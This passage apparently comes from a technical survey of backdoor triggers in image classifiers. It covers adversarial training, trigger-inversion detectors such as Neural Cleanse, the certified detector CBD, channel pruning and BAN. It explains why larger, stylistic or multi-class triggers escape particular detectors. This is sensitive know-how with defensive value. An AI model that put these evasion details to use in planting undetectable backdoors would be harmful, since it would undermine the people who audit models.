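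The comparison shows that a network can contain a highly effective patch backdoor without any measurable loss of L∞ robustness. The network is still vulnerable to an adversary who is allowed to repaint a few pixels. The comparison doesn't vary mask size within one kind of trigger.

### Why adversarial training favours patches

Weng and colleagues attribute their result to the kind of features each network uses. A normally trained network can rely on brittle features, patterns that predict the class well but disappear under a slight perturbation. Adversarial training discourages this, so the network depends more on robust features. An opaque patch is a robust feature because the adversary can barely dim it, and it always accompanies the target class in the poisoned data. Their saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction, suggest that the adversarially trained network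 did rely more on features people would recognise.

Weng and colleagues tested the role of slope more directly by penalising steep input gradients while training on CIFAR-10. As they strengthened the penalty, adversarial robustness rose from 0% to 13%, and the backdoor attack's success rate rose from 45% to 99%. Making the network less steep around its training images therefore made the patch easier to plant, whereas the small-trigger argument associates a backdoor with a steeper network.

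The saliency evidence for this account is thin. The paper was published at NeurIPS, where a reviewer objected that the explanation rested on a single image example. The meta-reviewer accepted that robust models use different features and so pick up clean-label triggers more readily, but doubted that "trade-off" was the best description. The term fits dirty-label patches less well, since they often succeed nearly 100% of the time with or without adversarial training.

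One of Weng and colleagues' triggers also suggests that a robust feature need not be obvious to people. The trigger sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, and they describe it as non-robust from a human perspective, yet adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 34% to 72%. Displacement offers a simpler explanation, because removing a strong blue value changes a pixel by much more than 8/255, whether or not people notice.

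### Changing the budget and the kind of perturbation

Gao and colleagues replied in 2022 that the effect depends on the perturbations the network trains against. They put a 3×3 checkerboard patch on 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, using clean labels, and trained ResNet-18 networks with several L∞ budgets. As the budget grew to 12/255, the attack success rate rose to 100%, in line with the earlier finding. At 16/255 the success rate dropped close to zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

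Gao and colleagues call the earlier findings incomplete because the earlier studies ignored the size of the budget. But the supplement by Weng and colleagues includes a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 16/255, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The two studies used different networks, and Weng and colleagues poisoned ten times as many images, which may explain the disagreement. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training suppresses patches better when fewer images are poisoned.

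The drop at 16/255 may mean that the network failed to learn the patch, with only 250 poisoned images and a training task hard enough to reduce clean accuracy by a quarter. Displacement doesn't explain the drop, because a black-and-white patch is far outside the 16/255 budget too.

Spatial adversarial training, in which the adversary moves pixels instead of changing their values, worked much better against patches. With it, Gao and colleagues kept about 85% clean accuracy and reduced the checkerboard's success to nearly zero. They suggest that the movement distorts the patch so badly that the network can't rely on it. For example, shifting a checkerboard of one-pixel squares by half a pixel can blend every black square with a white neighbour and leave uniform grey. A small spatial budget can therefore be enough to erase a patch whose pixel changes far exceed an L∞ budget.

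In the 2023 journal version, Gao and colleagues varied the patch from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, this time with dirty labels. Spatial training greatly reduced the attack success rate at every size. With a larger spatial budget, it also defended against the attack at most poisoning rates, but not at 10%.

Whole-image triggers showed the reverse pattern. The Hello Kitty blend still worked about 80% of the time after spatial training, probably because a large drawing looks much the same when its pixels move slightly. L∞ training with a budget of only 4/255 reduced its success to about 5%. The warping trigger failed under both kinds of training.

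The amount the blend changes an image roughly fits the L∞ results. If pixel values in a photograph and the drawing differ on average by a third of their range, a blend at 10% opacity changes a typical value by about 8/255, at 15% by 13/255 and at 20% by 17/255. With a training budget of 8/255, the sets of allowed images stop overlapping at 16/255. At that budget, Gao and colleagues almost eliminated the backdoor at opacities up to 15% and weakened it considerably at 20%. This comparison uses the average change, but L∞ measures the largest, which can be three times as big. The adversary can cancel most of such a trigger but can't hide it completely.

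The same reasoning fails in L2. On the same assumption about the values, the 10% blend has a typical L2 displacement of about 2.3, close to the 2.6 of a white 3×3 patch on a mid-grey corner. Both displacements far exceed a training budget of about 0.5, the patch's by a factor of more than five. Yet L2 training with that budget stopped the blend almost completely, while L2 training in general did poorly against patches.

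How the trigger spreads its displacement across the image probably matters too. A patch puts extreme pixel values in a fixed corner, where few natural images have anything similar. The blend spreads a weak signal over the objects in the picture, so the network may depend on faint cues that a small perturbation can erase.

### Random perturbations as a substitute

Finding the worst perturbation for every image is slow, so Gao and colleagues tested whether random ones would do. They used random spatial distortions against the patch and Gaussian pixel noise against the blend. The fairest comparison is between networks with similar clean accuracy, as in these results from Gao and colleagues:

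| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| 3×3 patch | Spatial adversarial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| 3×3 patch | Random spatial | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blend | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blend | L∞ adversarial, 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
| Blend | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 86.9% | 56.9% |

The random versions lost about as much clean accuracy, but the attack succeeded 45% or 57% of the time instead of 3% or 5%. Much of this difference comes from using random rather than worst-case perturbations. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves an image only 0.1 in the trigger's direction, while a 4/255 adversary can move it by up to 0.87 in total and direct most of that against the trigger.

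Stronger noise weakened the blend further. At σ = 0.2, the blend succeeded 13% of the time, but clean accuracy fell to 79%. In the journal version, Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with noise that changes every value by a fixed amount in a random direction. At about 87% clean accuracy, the blend succeeded 31% of the time after training with this random noise and less than 5% after adversarial training.

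When Gao and colleagues mixed 90% of the adversarial perturbation with 10% of a random one, clean accuracy improved by one or two percentage points and the backdoors stayed weak. When the adversarial share was only 60%, the protection against backdoors mostly disappeared.

Since a defender rarely knows the trigger's form, Gao and colleagues also trained against spatial and L∞ perturbations together. In the 2022 version of their paper, this kept the success rate of all seven attacks on CIFAR-10 below 6%, but average clean accuracy was 82% instead of 94%. The combination was less reliable on CIFAR-100, where one blended trigger still worked 23% of the time.

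### Triggered images that resist perturbation

Zhao and Wressnegger found a related difference in networks they trained normally on poisoned data. They attacked every training image with perturbations of at most 2/255 and checked whether the prediction changed. Predictions changed easily for clean images and for images with a blended or warped trigger, but images with a patch trigger mostly kept the target label.

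This agrees with the geometry of the crossing point, since a patch can put the triggered image much deeper inside the target region, in L∞ distance, than a faint trigger can. Adversarial training failed to remove the same triggers that withstood a small worst-case perturbation after ordinary training.

Zhao and Wressnegger built a defence on this difference. They train a network normally for 20 passes through the data, attack each training image, and discard the images whose predictions are hardest to change. They then train a new network adversarially on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the share of training images with the simple patch from 10% to 0.13%. It removed almost none of the blended images, but adversarial training countered those. The finished networks had a robust accuracy of about 47%, and none of the seven triggers worked more than 7% of the time. A defender can therefore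 have both adversarial robustness and poisoning resistance, at least against these attacks, so a strict trade-off between them is unlikely.

Adversarial training can fail to stop a backdoor even when the trigger changes the input only slightly. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker control of training and built a trigger of at most 8/255 from features of the target class. The trigger still succeeded about 90% of the time on a ResNet-18 after adversarial training. By the distance bound, that network is robust to 8/255 perturbations on at most about a tenth of the images outside the target class.

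Adversarial training can also fail without an attacker. Fast adversarial training saves time by replacing PGD's repeated steps with a single step, but the network sometimes suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while still withstanding single-step attacks. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) links it to a backdoor mechanism.

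## Detectors that rely on small triggers

If a small trigger makes it possible to move any image into the target class with a small change, a defender can look for a class that takes unusually small changes to reach. *Neural Cleanse* looks for a class that images can be moved into with a small mask, while *CBD* relies on the trigger moving images only a small L2 distance. The successes and failures of these detectors are evidence about how small triggers affect a network.

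### Searching for the smallest pattern

*Neural Cleanse* works by trigger inversion. The defender has the trained network and some correctly labelled clean images, but has never seen the trigger. Wang and colleagues treat each class c in turn as a possible target and solve

min over m and t of Σ ℓ(f((1−m)⊙x + m⊙t), c) + λ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the clean images x. The mask m and pattern t act as they do in a patch trigger, except that each mask entry can take any value from 0 to 1, which lets gradient descent adjust it gradually. The first term is low when the pattern sends clean images to class c. The second adds up the mask's entries and so penalises patterns that cover many pixels. The procedure has four steps:

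1. For one class, adjust the mask and the pattern together to reduce the total.
2. Tune λ along the way, so that the mask shrinks but the pattern still sends more than 99% of the clean images to that class.
3. Repeat for every class and record the L1 norm of each final mask.
4. Flag any class whose norm is abnormally small compared with the others.

A trigger's mask norm is different from its displacement. On a 32×32 image, an opaque 3×3 patch has a mask norm of 9 and a whole-image blend at 10% opacity has a mask norm of 102, but their largest possible L2 displacements are about the same (5.2 and 5.5).

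Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two, face-recognition networks from another team, had triggers covering 7%. In all six, the target class had a smaller mask than any other class, and the outlier test flagged it. The test flagged none of the six matching clean networks. This supports one part of the small-trigger argument, since planting a trigger shrank the mask needed to send images in general to the target class.

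The recovered masks were also smaller than the planted ones. The norm was 12 instead of 16 for handwritten digits, and 171 instead of 576 for one of the face networks. For one of the 7% triggers, a square, it was 311 instead of 3,481, and the recovered pattern was in a different part of the image. The trigger's size is therefore only an upper limit on the length of the shortcut, and training can create a much shorter one than the attacker intended.

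### The outlier test with ten classes

Suppose a network for 28×28 images has ten classes, and the search gives these mask norms:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask norm | 12 | 74 | 66 | 95 | 58 | 81 | 70 | 88 | 63 | 77 |
| Distance from the median | 60 | 2 | 6 | 23 | 14 | 9 | 2 | 16 | 9 | 5 |

The median norm is 72. The median of the distances in the last row, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 9. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 13.3, which would estimate the standard deviation if the norms were normally distributed. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by the scaled MAD. For class 0 it is 60/13.3, or 4.5. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its norm is below the median, so they would flag only class 0.

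In this example, the test flags any norm below about 45. If the recovered mask is as large as the planted one, a 6×6 trigger has an index of 2.7 and a 7×7 trigger has an index of 1.7. The test detects the 6×6 trigger but misses the 7×7 one, even if both backdoors work perfectly.

The test also fails if too many classes have backdoors. If five of the ten classes have norms of 12 to 16, the median falls to 45, the MAD rises to 32, and the class with a norm of 12 has an index of only 0.7. Wang and colleagues could detect backdoors in up to three of the ten digit classes.

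A threshold of 2 also produces false alarms. If the ten norms of a clean network were independent and normally distributed, at least one would fall more than two standard deviations below the average about 21% of the time. When Xiang and colleagues ran *Neural Cleanse* on clean networks, it wrongly flagged 20% of those trained on CIFAR-10, 20% of those trained on traffic signs and 40% of those trained on house numbers.

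### Why larger triggers escape

As a trigger grows, the mask for the target class grows too, until it is no longer smaller than the masks for other classes. Three studies report quite different limits for *Neural Cleanse*:

| Study | Data | Largest patch detected | Smallest patch missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Traffic signs, 43 classes | 14×14 (19% of the image) | 16×16 (25%) |
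| Rah and Cho | Handwritten digits | 4×4 (2%) | 8×8 (8%) |
| *CatchBackdoor* | Handwritten digits | 7×7 (6%) | 10×10 (13%) |
| *CatchBackdoor* | CIFAR-10 | 7×7 (5%) | 10×10 (10%) |

Wang and colleagues also detected triggers covering up to 18% of a digit image and up to 39% of a face image. They explain that these limits depend on how large a pattern must be to make the model assign images to a class without a backdoor. They argue that this size tends to be larger when there are more classes, as in the face dataset, which had 1,283, so a larger planted trigger can still stand out as unusually small.

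The limit of 8×8 pixels comes from Rah and Cho's *Reliable backdoor attack detection for various size of backdoor triggers* (2025). They poisoned 3% of the training data for a small convolutional network by adding a white square to the corner of images of the digit 9 and labelling them as 0. In 50 tests at each size, *Neural Cleanse* detected 94% to 98% of the backdoors with patches of up to 4×4 pixels and none with patches of 8×8 or 16×16. They tested no sizes between 4×4 and 8×8, so the limit could be lower than 8×8.

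Their attack used only one source class, which may explain why the limit is much lower than the 18% that Wang and colleagues found for digits. A pattern that only has to turn 9s into 3s can be smaller than one that has to turn every digit into a 3. The masks for the other classes are then smaller too, so the planted trigger stands out less.

*CatchBackdoor* (2021) gives a limit of 13×13 pixels, but its detailed results show *Neural Cleanse* failing at 10×10 on both digits and CIFAR-10. The experiment used 5% poisoning, with LeNet-5 on digits and AlexNet on CIFAR-10. It also used a different criterion, counting a backdoor as detected if more than half of 500 images carrying the recovered pattern changed class. K-Arm, a later method built on *Neural Cleanse*, still worked at 10×10 on digits and at 13×13 on CIFAR-10. *CatchBackdoor*'s own detector, which follows the neurons that contribute most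 to a decision instead of looking for a small pattern, worked up to 22×22.

Rah and Cho avoided the size limit by searching in the opposite direction, starting from a triggered image and measuring how much it had to change to reach each of the other classes. Returning the image to its original class took an unusually small change, which revealed 94% to 98% of the backdoors at every trigger size, including 16×16. The method requires a suspicious image that already contains the trigger. The result suggests that a triggered 9 remains closer to the other 9s than to any other class except the backdoor's target, even when the patch covers a third of the image.

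*Pick your Poison* (2023) points out that a natural-looking reflection can have a large L1 norm, so *Neural Cleanse* may recover the trigger correctly but not flag it. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) note that such methods also miss triggers that change an image's style, because they look for a fixed pattern of pixels.

### Small triggers in clean networks

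*Neural Cleanse* assumes that an unusually small pattern was planted. *TABOR* (2019) described a recovered pattern that looked like a planted trigger but was in the wrong part of the image, and attributed it to a backdoor "naturally existing" in the network. Two studies in 2022 found much more evidence of such natural triggers.

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) improved the search for triggers. *Neural Cleanse* multiplies the mask by the pattern and optimises both at once, which creates many local optima where the search can get stuck. It often returns a mask with hundreds of faint entries that it can't remove without losing the trigger's effect. Tao and colleagues instead optimised the pixel changes directly, using functions that push each change towards either zero or the maximum.

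In a clean CIFAR-10 network, *Neural Cleanse* needed to change 725 pixels to make the network classify 66% of airplanes as dogs, while the new method reached 83% with 39 pixels. In a clean ImageNet network, *Neural Cleanse* changed 27,000 pixels and got 28% of loggerhead turtles classified as kangaroos, compared with 70% for the new method with 822 pixels, about 1.6% of the image. A poor search can therefore make clean networks look harder to fool with a patch than they are.

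Those patterns had to work on only one source class. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, also found natural triggers that work on images in general. In a clean VGG16 network, a patch of about 22×22 pixels sent 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, while the trigger planted in a poisoned ImageNet network they used for comparison covered 4.6%.

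Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65. The search covered many kinds of trigger, including changes of style and words inserted in text, so not all 315 are small patches. Tao and colleagues attribute the backdoors mainly to the make-up of the training data. Reese and colleagues give a similar explanation in their 2026 report on TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on detecting backdoors, using the example of a network that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

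The 22×22 patch has a small mask, but its 1,452 colour values can move an image by up to 38 in L2 distance, compared with at most 12 for a perturbation of 8/255 on the same image. A standard test of adversarial robustness wouldn't include this patch. Tao and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that making a network more robust to ordinary adversarial examples does little to remove backdoor vulnerabilities.

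Natural triggers make it harder to tell whether a backdoor caused a network's vulnerability to small patches. Pang and colleagues found single-pixel triggers in backdoored networks but not in clean ones, so planting a trigger can create a new weakness. But a clean network may already be vulnerable to slightly larger patches. In object detection, planted and natural weaknesses can be hard to distinguish. According to Reese and colleagues, patches can fool clean detectors more than half the time, while the patterns that inversion recovers from backdoored detectors often work only 50% to 70% of the time.

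### A guarantee based on displacement

The certified detector *CBD* works without searching for a trigger. It flags a network with a high local dominant probability, which means that the network assigns many noisy copies of clean images from different classes to the same class.

For example, suppose a ten-class network with a backdoor is tested on noisy copies of one image from each class. It assigns 40% of the copies of the nine other images to the target class, along with 95% of the copies of the target class's own image. The local dominant probability is then (9 × 0.40 + 0.95)/10, or about 46%. The noise has to be strong enough to move a clean image into the backdoor's region, but if it is too strong, clean networks may also give almost every copy the same label.

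To decide what counts as high, the defender trains a set of clean "shadow" networks on a small separate dataset. Xiang and colleagues usually trained 100. In the basic version, *CBD* raises an alarm if the inspected network's value exceeds that of at least 95 shadow networks. Some shadow networks have unusually high values because they have little training data, so the defender can treat the top 20 as outliers, which lowers the requirement to 76 networks.

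The guarantee follows from the earlier bound on the share of noisy clean images that go to the target class. Let s be the alarm threshold, σ the strength of the noise, π the lowest probability that the trigger survives the noise on any of the chosen images, and r the largest L2 displacement on those images. That share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − r/σ), and detection is certain if this minimum exceeds s, which means that

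r < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Suppose s is 0.4 and σ is 1.14. If the trigger survives noise 90% of the time, *CBD* is guaranteed to detect any trigger with a displacement below 1.75. The limit rises to 2.9 if the trigger survives 99% of the time and falls to 0.6 if it survives 60% of the time. At 40%, *CBD* is not guaranteed to detect a trigger of any size. It would be guaranteed to detect a 3×3 patch with the full displacement of 5.2 only if noise broke the patch less than about once in 100,000 tries.

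Small triggers that survive noise are the most likely to be detected, because they affect clean images the most. The table gives the percentage of backdoored networks that *CBD* detected, with the percentage for which the theorem guaranteed detection in brackets. In all the results, the top 20% of shadow networks count as outliers, and the first row uses the best noise strength for each dataset.

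| Trigger | Traffic signs | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, L2 displacement up to 0.75 | 100 (98) | 100 (84) | 98 (98) |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 95 (85) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
| 2×2 patch | 90 (15) | 95 (65) | 75 (25) |
| Whole-image blend, 10% opacity | 95 (35) | 90 (80) | 60 (40) |

The guarantees were weakest for the patch, whose displacement can be much larger than the chessboard's. *CBD* still detected most of the patches that had no guarantee, because the theorem assumes the worst possible shape for the target region and real regions can be easier to detect.

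Treating some shadow networks as outliers causes more false alarms. With many shadow networks, the theoretical limit on the false-alarm rate is about 5% in the basic version and 24% when the top 20% are excluded. In the tests with the last three triggers, the version with the exclusion wrongly flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 networks and none on the other two datasets. The limit also depends on shadow networks tending to have higher values than the fully trained networks under inspection, as they did in the experiments.

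How well K-Arm works depends heavily on how "small" is defined. It is built to find triggers with small masks, and the patch has the smallest. When Xiang and colleagues set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean networks, it found all the CIFAR-10 networks with the patch, 80% of those with the chessboard and 55% of those with the blend. CBD relies on small displacements and did best on the chessboard. Neural Cleanse found 95% of the networks with the chessboard but only 35% of those with the patch, perhaps because its search got stuck in local optima. *Pick your Poison* reports that local optima can stop Neural Cleanse from finding even the patch backdoors it was designed for.

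### How much disturbance a trigger can take

A trigger's displacement doesn't determine how far the triggered image is from the decision boundary. *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) measures that distance with the trigger effective radius. For one triggered image, the radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer when only the pixels under the trigger can be altered. The network's radius is the average over many triggered images.

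The radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, depends on how steeply the margin changes near the triggered image. If the target class leads by a margin of b, and this margin can change by at most L per unit of distance, the radius is at least b/L. A steeper slope therefore allows a smaller radius, although a large lead can offset this.

The earlier linear and single-ReLU examples use the same white 3×3 trigger with the same displacement. The radius is 1.3 in the linear network but only about 0.1 in the ReLU network, which is much steeper near the triggered image.

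The radius can't be larger than the displacement, because removing a working trigger changes only the pixels under it and restores the original answer. A trigger with a displacement of 0.1 therefore always has a boundary within that distance in at least one direction. It may still work under most random noise, which seldom points in the worst direction.

Zhu and colleagues measured the radius for ten kinds of backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks. For each attack, they compared the radius with how well *Neural Cleanse* separated ten backdoored networks from ten clean ones. They measured this separation by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Attacks with a larger radius were generally easier to detect, and the radius accounted for 60% of the variation in AUC (r² = 0.60).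 Ten attacks is a small sample for estimating a correlation, and the attacks differed in trigger type, so the radius may not explain the whole pattern.

The link makes sense because the search follows gradients. It can reach a wide target region with gentle slopes from many starting points, but can step over a narrow, steep one. Zhu and colleagues also observed that a network's response to the trigger was often more resistant to noise than its ordinary classifications, which agrees with the backdoor smoothing that Grosse and colleagues found. Trigger inversion has therefore worked well partly because common backdoors are robust and fairly flat around triggered images. This kind of detector is more likely to miss a backdoor that is very steep there.

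A trigger can be both hard to see and fragile, like the warping trigger *WaNet*, which slight noise disabled. Xiang and colleagues suggest that certified detection and certified training could eventually complement each other, with detection catching robust triggers and training stopping weak ones.

### Trigger robustness and side effects in the TrojAI report

Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme's competitions, especially as the models grew larger. In the four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021, the best inversion methods had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93. Another team's inversion method scored between 0.61 and 0.71 in three of those rounds. The best methods reached 1.00 in a later round on language models.

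They also caution that the method assumes the trigger is consistent and small in feature space, and that it can struggle if several triggers share a target class or if the trigger resembles ordinary data. The search can also be slow. Older scanners, including *Neural Cleanse*, took about 50 hours on average to check one object detector, while the competition allowed ten minutes.

The report includes a theory of what makes a backdoor detectable. It compares two distributions of inputs and labels. One describes the ordinary task, and the other describes the same task with triggered inputs and the attacker's labels mixed in. The "task distance" d between them is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. According to the theory, a backdoor is easier to detect if this distance is large. The report bounds it by

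(β/Z − (1−Δ)/κ) · P(B) ≤ d ≤ (β/Z) · P(B)

B is the set of inputs on which the trigger works, and P(B) is its probability in ordinary data. β is the weight of the triggered inputs in the backdoor distribution, κ is how much rarer triggered inputs are than their clean versions in ordinary data, and Δ is how much the outputs for triggered inputs differ between the two tasks. Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The bound holds if κβ is at least 1.

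If the trigger never appears in ordinary data, κ is infinite and the two limits are equal. With β = 0.1, the distance is then 4.8% if the trigger works on half of all inputs and 8.3% if it works on 90%.

According to Reese and colleagues, a robust trigger, meaning one that still works after slight changes, activates the backdoor on more inputs, which increases P(B) and the task distance. This agrees with Xiang and colleagues and with Zhu and colleagues, who found that robust triggers are easier to detect. Reese and colleagues do not measure how much each factor affects detection.

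Real training also produces "side-effect inputs", which contain no trigger but which the backdoored network classifies differently from clean networks. They raise β, which makes the backdoor easier to detect. If a small trigger makes a network fragile, the noisy or slightly perturbed images that the backdoor causes it to misclassify are side-effect inputs. The bound doesn't include the trigger's size, which matters only if it changes the quantities that the bound does include. A faint trigger and an opaque patch could work on the same share of images, but the faint trigger's backdoor would be easier to detect if it also changed the network's answers for many noisy images.

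## Sensitivity of channels and neurons inside backdoored networks

For a small trigger to work, the network's output must change steeply somewhere between the clean image and the triggered one, but the slope bound doesn't show which parts of the network cause this. A few internal units might react strongly to the trigger, or thousands might each react a little. Researchers have examined networks' weights, changed them, or added noise inside the network, and found that many backdoors depend on a few unusually sensitive units. But those units can stay inactive on clean images, so finding them doesn't show that the network's predictions on clean images are fragile.

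### How strongly a channel can react

Each layer of a convolutional network contains many channels, distinct from the image's colour channels. Each one applies a learned filter across its input and outputs a map of where the filter responds. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) defines the channel Lipschitz constant as the largest ratio, over all pairs of images, of the difference between a channel's outputs to the difference between the images.

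They bound this constant using only the network's weights. For a channel in layer l,

channel Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₗ₋₁‖

where w is the channel's own weights and W₁ to Wₗ₋₁ are the weight matrices of the earlier layers. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If two earlier layers can each double a change and the channel's own weights can triple it, the bound is 12. Exact norms are expensive to compute for convolutions, so Zheng and colleagues approximate them with smaller matrices.

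The Lipschitz constant covers every possible image, so a high value may reflect a steep region far from any clean image. In the earlier single-ReLU patch detector, for example, the unit is max(0, S − 26), where S is the sum of 27 colour values, each with a weight of 1. Its Lipschitz constant is √27, about 5.2, even though the unit outputs zero when the corner is mid-grey.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the trigger acts on the channels with high bounds. They ran the same test images with and without a patch trigger through a backdoored ResNet-18 and recorded how much each channel's output changed. The channels that changed most usually had abnormally high bounds. A defender can compute the bounds without knowing the trigger, which is needed to measure these changes.

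### Pruning the most sensitive channels

All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so the defender only has to compare their own weights. The pruning rule removes any channel whose norm exceeds

mean + u × standard deviation

with both statistics taken over the layer. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for TinyImageNet.

Suppose 62 of a layer's 64 channels have a norm of 1 and two have a norm of 3. With u = 3, the threshold is 2.1, so the rule removes both outliers. If ten channels have a norm of 3 instead, the threshold rises to 3.5 and the rule removes none. The rule therefore works best when a backdoor depends on only a few channels in each layer.

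The table shows the effect on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Trigger or attack | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch, one target class | 100 | 1.4 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| 3×3 patch, each class moved to the next | 93.9 | 1.1 | 94.6 | 93.7 |
| Trigger optimised to excite chosen neurons | 100 | 2.1 | 94.1 | 93.5 |
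| Clean-label attack | 100 | 2.8 | 93.1 | 91.9 |
| Whole-image blend | 99.6 | 1.9 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 97.9 | 9.9 | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 99.7 | 0.6 | 94.5 | 94.1 |

The method needs no images and took about three seconds on an ordinary processor. On TinyImageNet, it reduced the average attack success rate from 97% to 2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point.

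As Zheng and colleagues lowered u and pruned more channels, the backdoors failed well before clean accuracy dropped. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because removing the sensitive channels removed the backdoor. But they didn't measure adversarial or noise robustness before and after pruning, so the experiment doesn't show whether those channels had made the network's predictions on clean images fragile. The pruning rule also worked against blended and warping triggers, so the sensitivity isn't specific to triggers with small masks.

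A channel's norm can also change without changing the network's behaviour. In the patch detector, dividing the unit's incoming weights and its constant by ten and multiplying its outgoing weight by ten leaves every margin the same but lowers the unit's Lipschitz constant from 5.2 to 0.52.

### Perturbing weights until the backdoor appears

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, leave the images alone and perturb the network. They multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its constant by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ can differ between neurons but must lie between −ε and ε. PGD then searches for the values that most increase the loss on clean images:

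max over δ and ξ of Σ ℓ(f(x; (1+δ)w, (1+ξ)b), y)

Wu and Wang compared a clean ResNet-18 with two backdoored ones. At the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors, mostly by predicting the target class. The clean network's errors favoured a different class.

Their explanation is that backdoor neurons are inactive on clean images and that a change in the weights can activate them. The patch detector shows how this could work. For a mid-grey corner, S is 13.5, so the unit receives 13.5 − 26 and stays off. If its weight grows by a third and its constant shrinks by a third, it receives 18 − 17.3 and switches on. The margin falls from 5 to −1.7, although the image hasn't changed and its gradient was zero in the original network. This kind of test measures how much the weights must change before the network misclassifies clean images, not how far those images are from the decision boundary.

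Wu and Wang also used the perturbations to choose neurons to prune. With 500 clean images, they reduced the success rate of five of six attacks to below 1% and the sixth to 4%, while clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. In a small digit classifier, removing two neurons reduced the attack success rate to 0.4%. Later tests were less consistent. After this kind of pruning, Zheng and colleagues found that one patch backdoor still worked 86% of the time, and Xu and colleagues found that a blended-trigger backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

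### BAN and the patch that detectors missed

*BAN*, the detector that Xu and colleagues built, uses the same kind of weight perturbation. The effect varied between random starts, so they added a step that tries to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones. The procedure is:

1. Use PGD to find the weight perturbation that most increases the loss on a small set of clean images.
2. Find a mask m over the network's final features, such that the features inside the mask classify clean images well and those outside it classify them badly. A penalty keeps the mask small.
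3. Run clean images through the perturbed network using only the features outside the mask.
4. Flag the network if it assigns an unusually large share of these images to one class.

A weakness in recent detectors motivated the method. BTI-DBF, an earlier method that also separates features, detected every network backdoored with BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels in an image. But it missed most networks backdoored with a simple 3×3 patch. It had no penalty on mask size, so the mask could grow to include nearly every feature and leave none for the backdoor. The table shows how many of 20 ResNet-18 networks each method flagged on CIFAR-10.

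| Network | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with mask penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3×3 patch | 20 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Blend | 20 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 11 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 0 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| BppAttack | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Over three architectures, *BAN* classified 97% of networks correctly, compared with 61% for *Neural Cleanse*.

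The patch was hard for feature-based detectors to find because it left only a weak trace in the final features. With the mask penalty, the features outside the mask gave a loss on clean images of 0.26 in a network with the patch and 2.80 in a network with BppAttack. The low loss means those features still identified clean images correctly, so the mask hadn't isolated the backdoor.

The trace grew with the amount of poisoning. When Xu and colleagues raised the poisoned share from 1% to 50% with the same 3×3 patch, the loss rose from 0.17 to 4.27 and clean accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. How prominent a backdoor is inside a network can therefore change a lot even when its trigger stays the same.

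The appendix to *BAN* that links small triggers to a high Lipschitz constant also relates that constant to weight perturbations but doesn't measure the constant. Xu and colleagues caution that estimates of Lipschitz constants are often too high. They add that Zheng and colleagues don't fully explain how the constants of individual channels relate to that of the whole network.

### Random noise on activations

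Finding the worst weight perturbation requires optimisation. Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, instead add random Gaussian noise to the network's activations, the outputs of its internal units. The standard deviation is 100, strong enough that the network's predictions no longer depend on the input. They repeat the test many times, record how often each class wins, and compute a "benign score":

β = (1 − p) × (s_rest / s_all)

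Here p is the share of runs won by the most common class, s_all is the standard deviation of all the classes' shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation without the most common class. The score is 0 if one class wins every run, and 0.49 if ten classes win 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5, 3, 1 and 1% of the runs.

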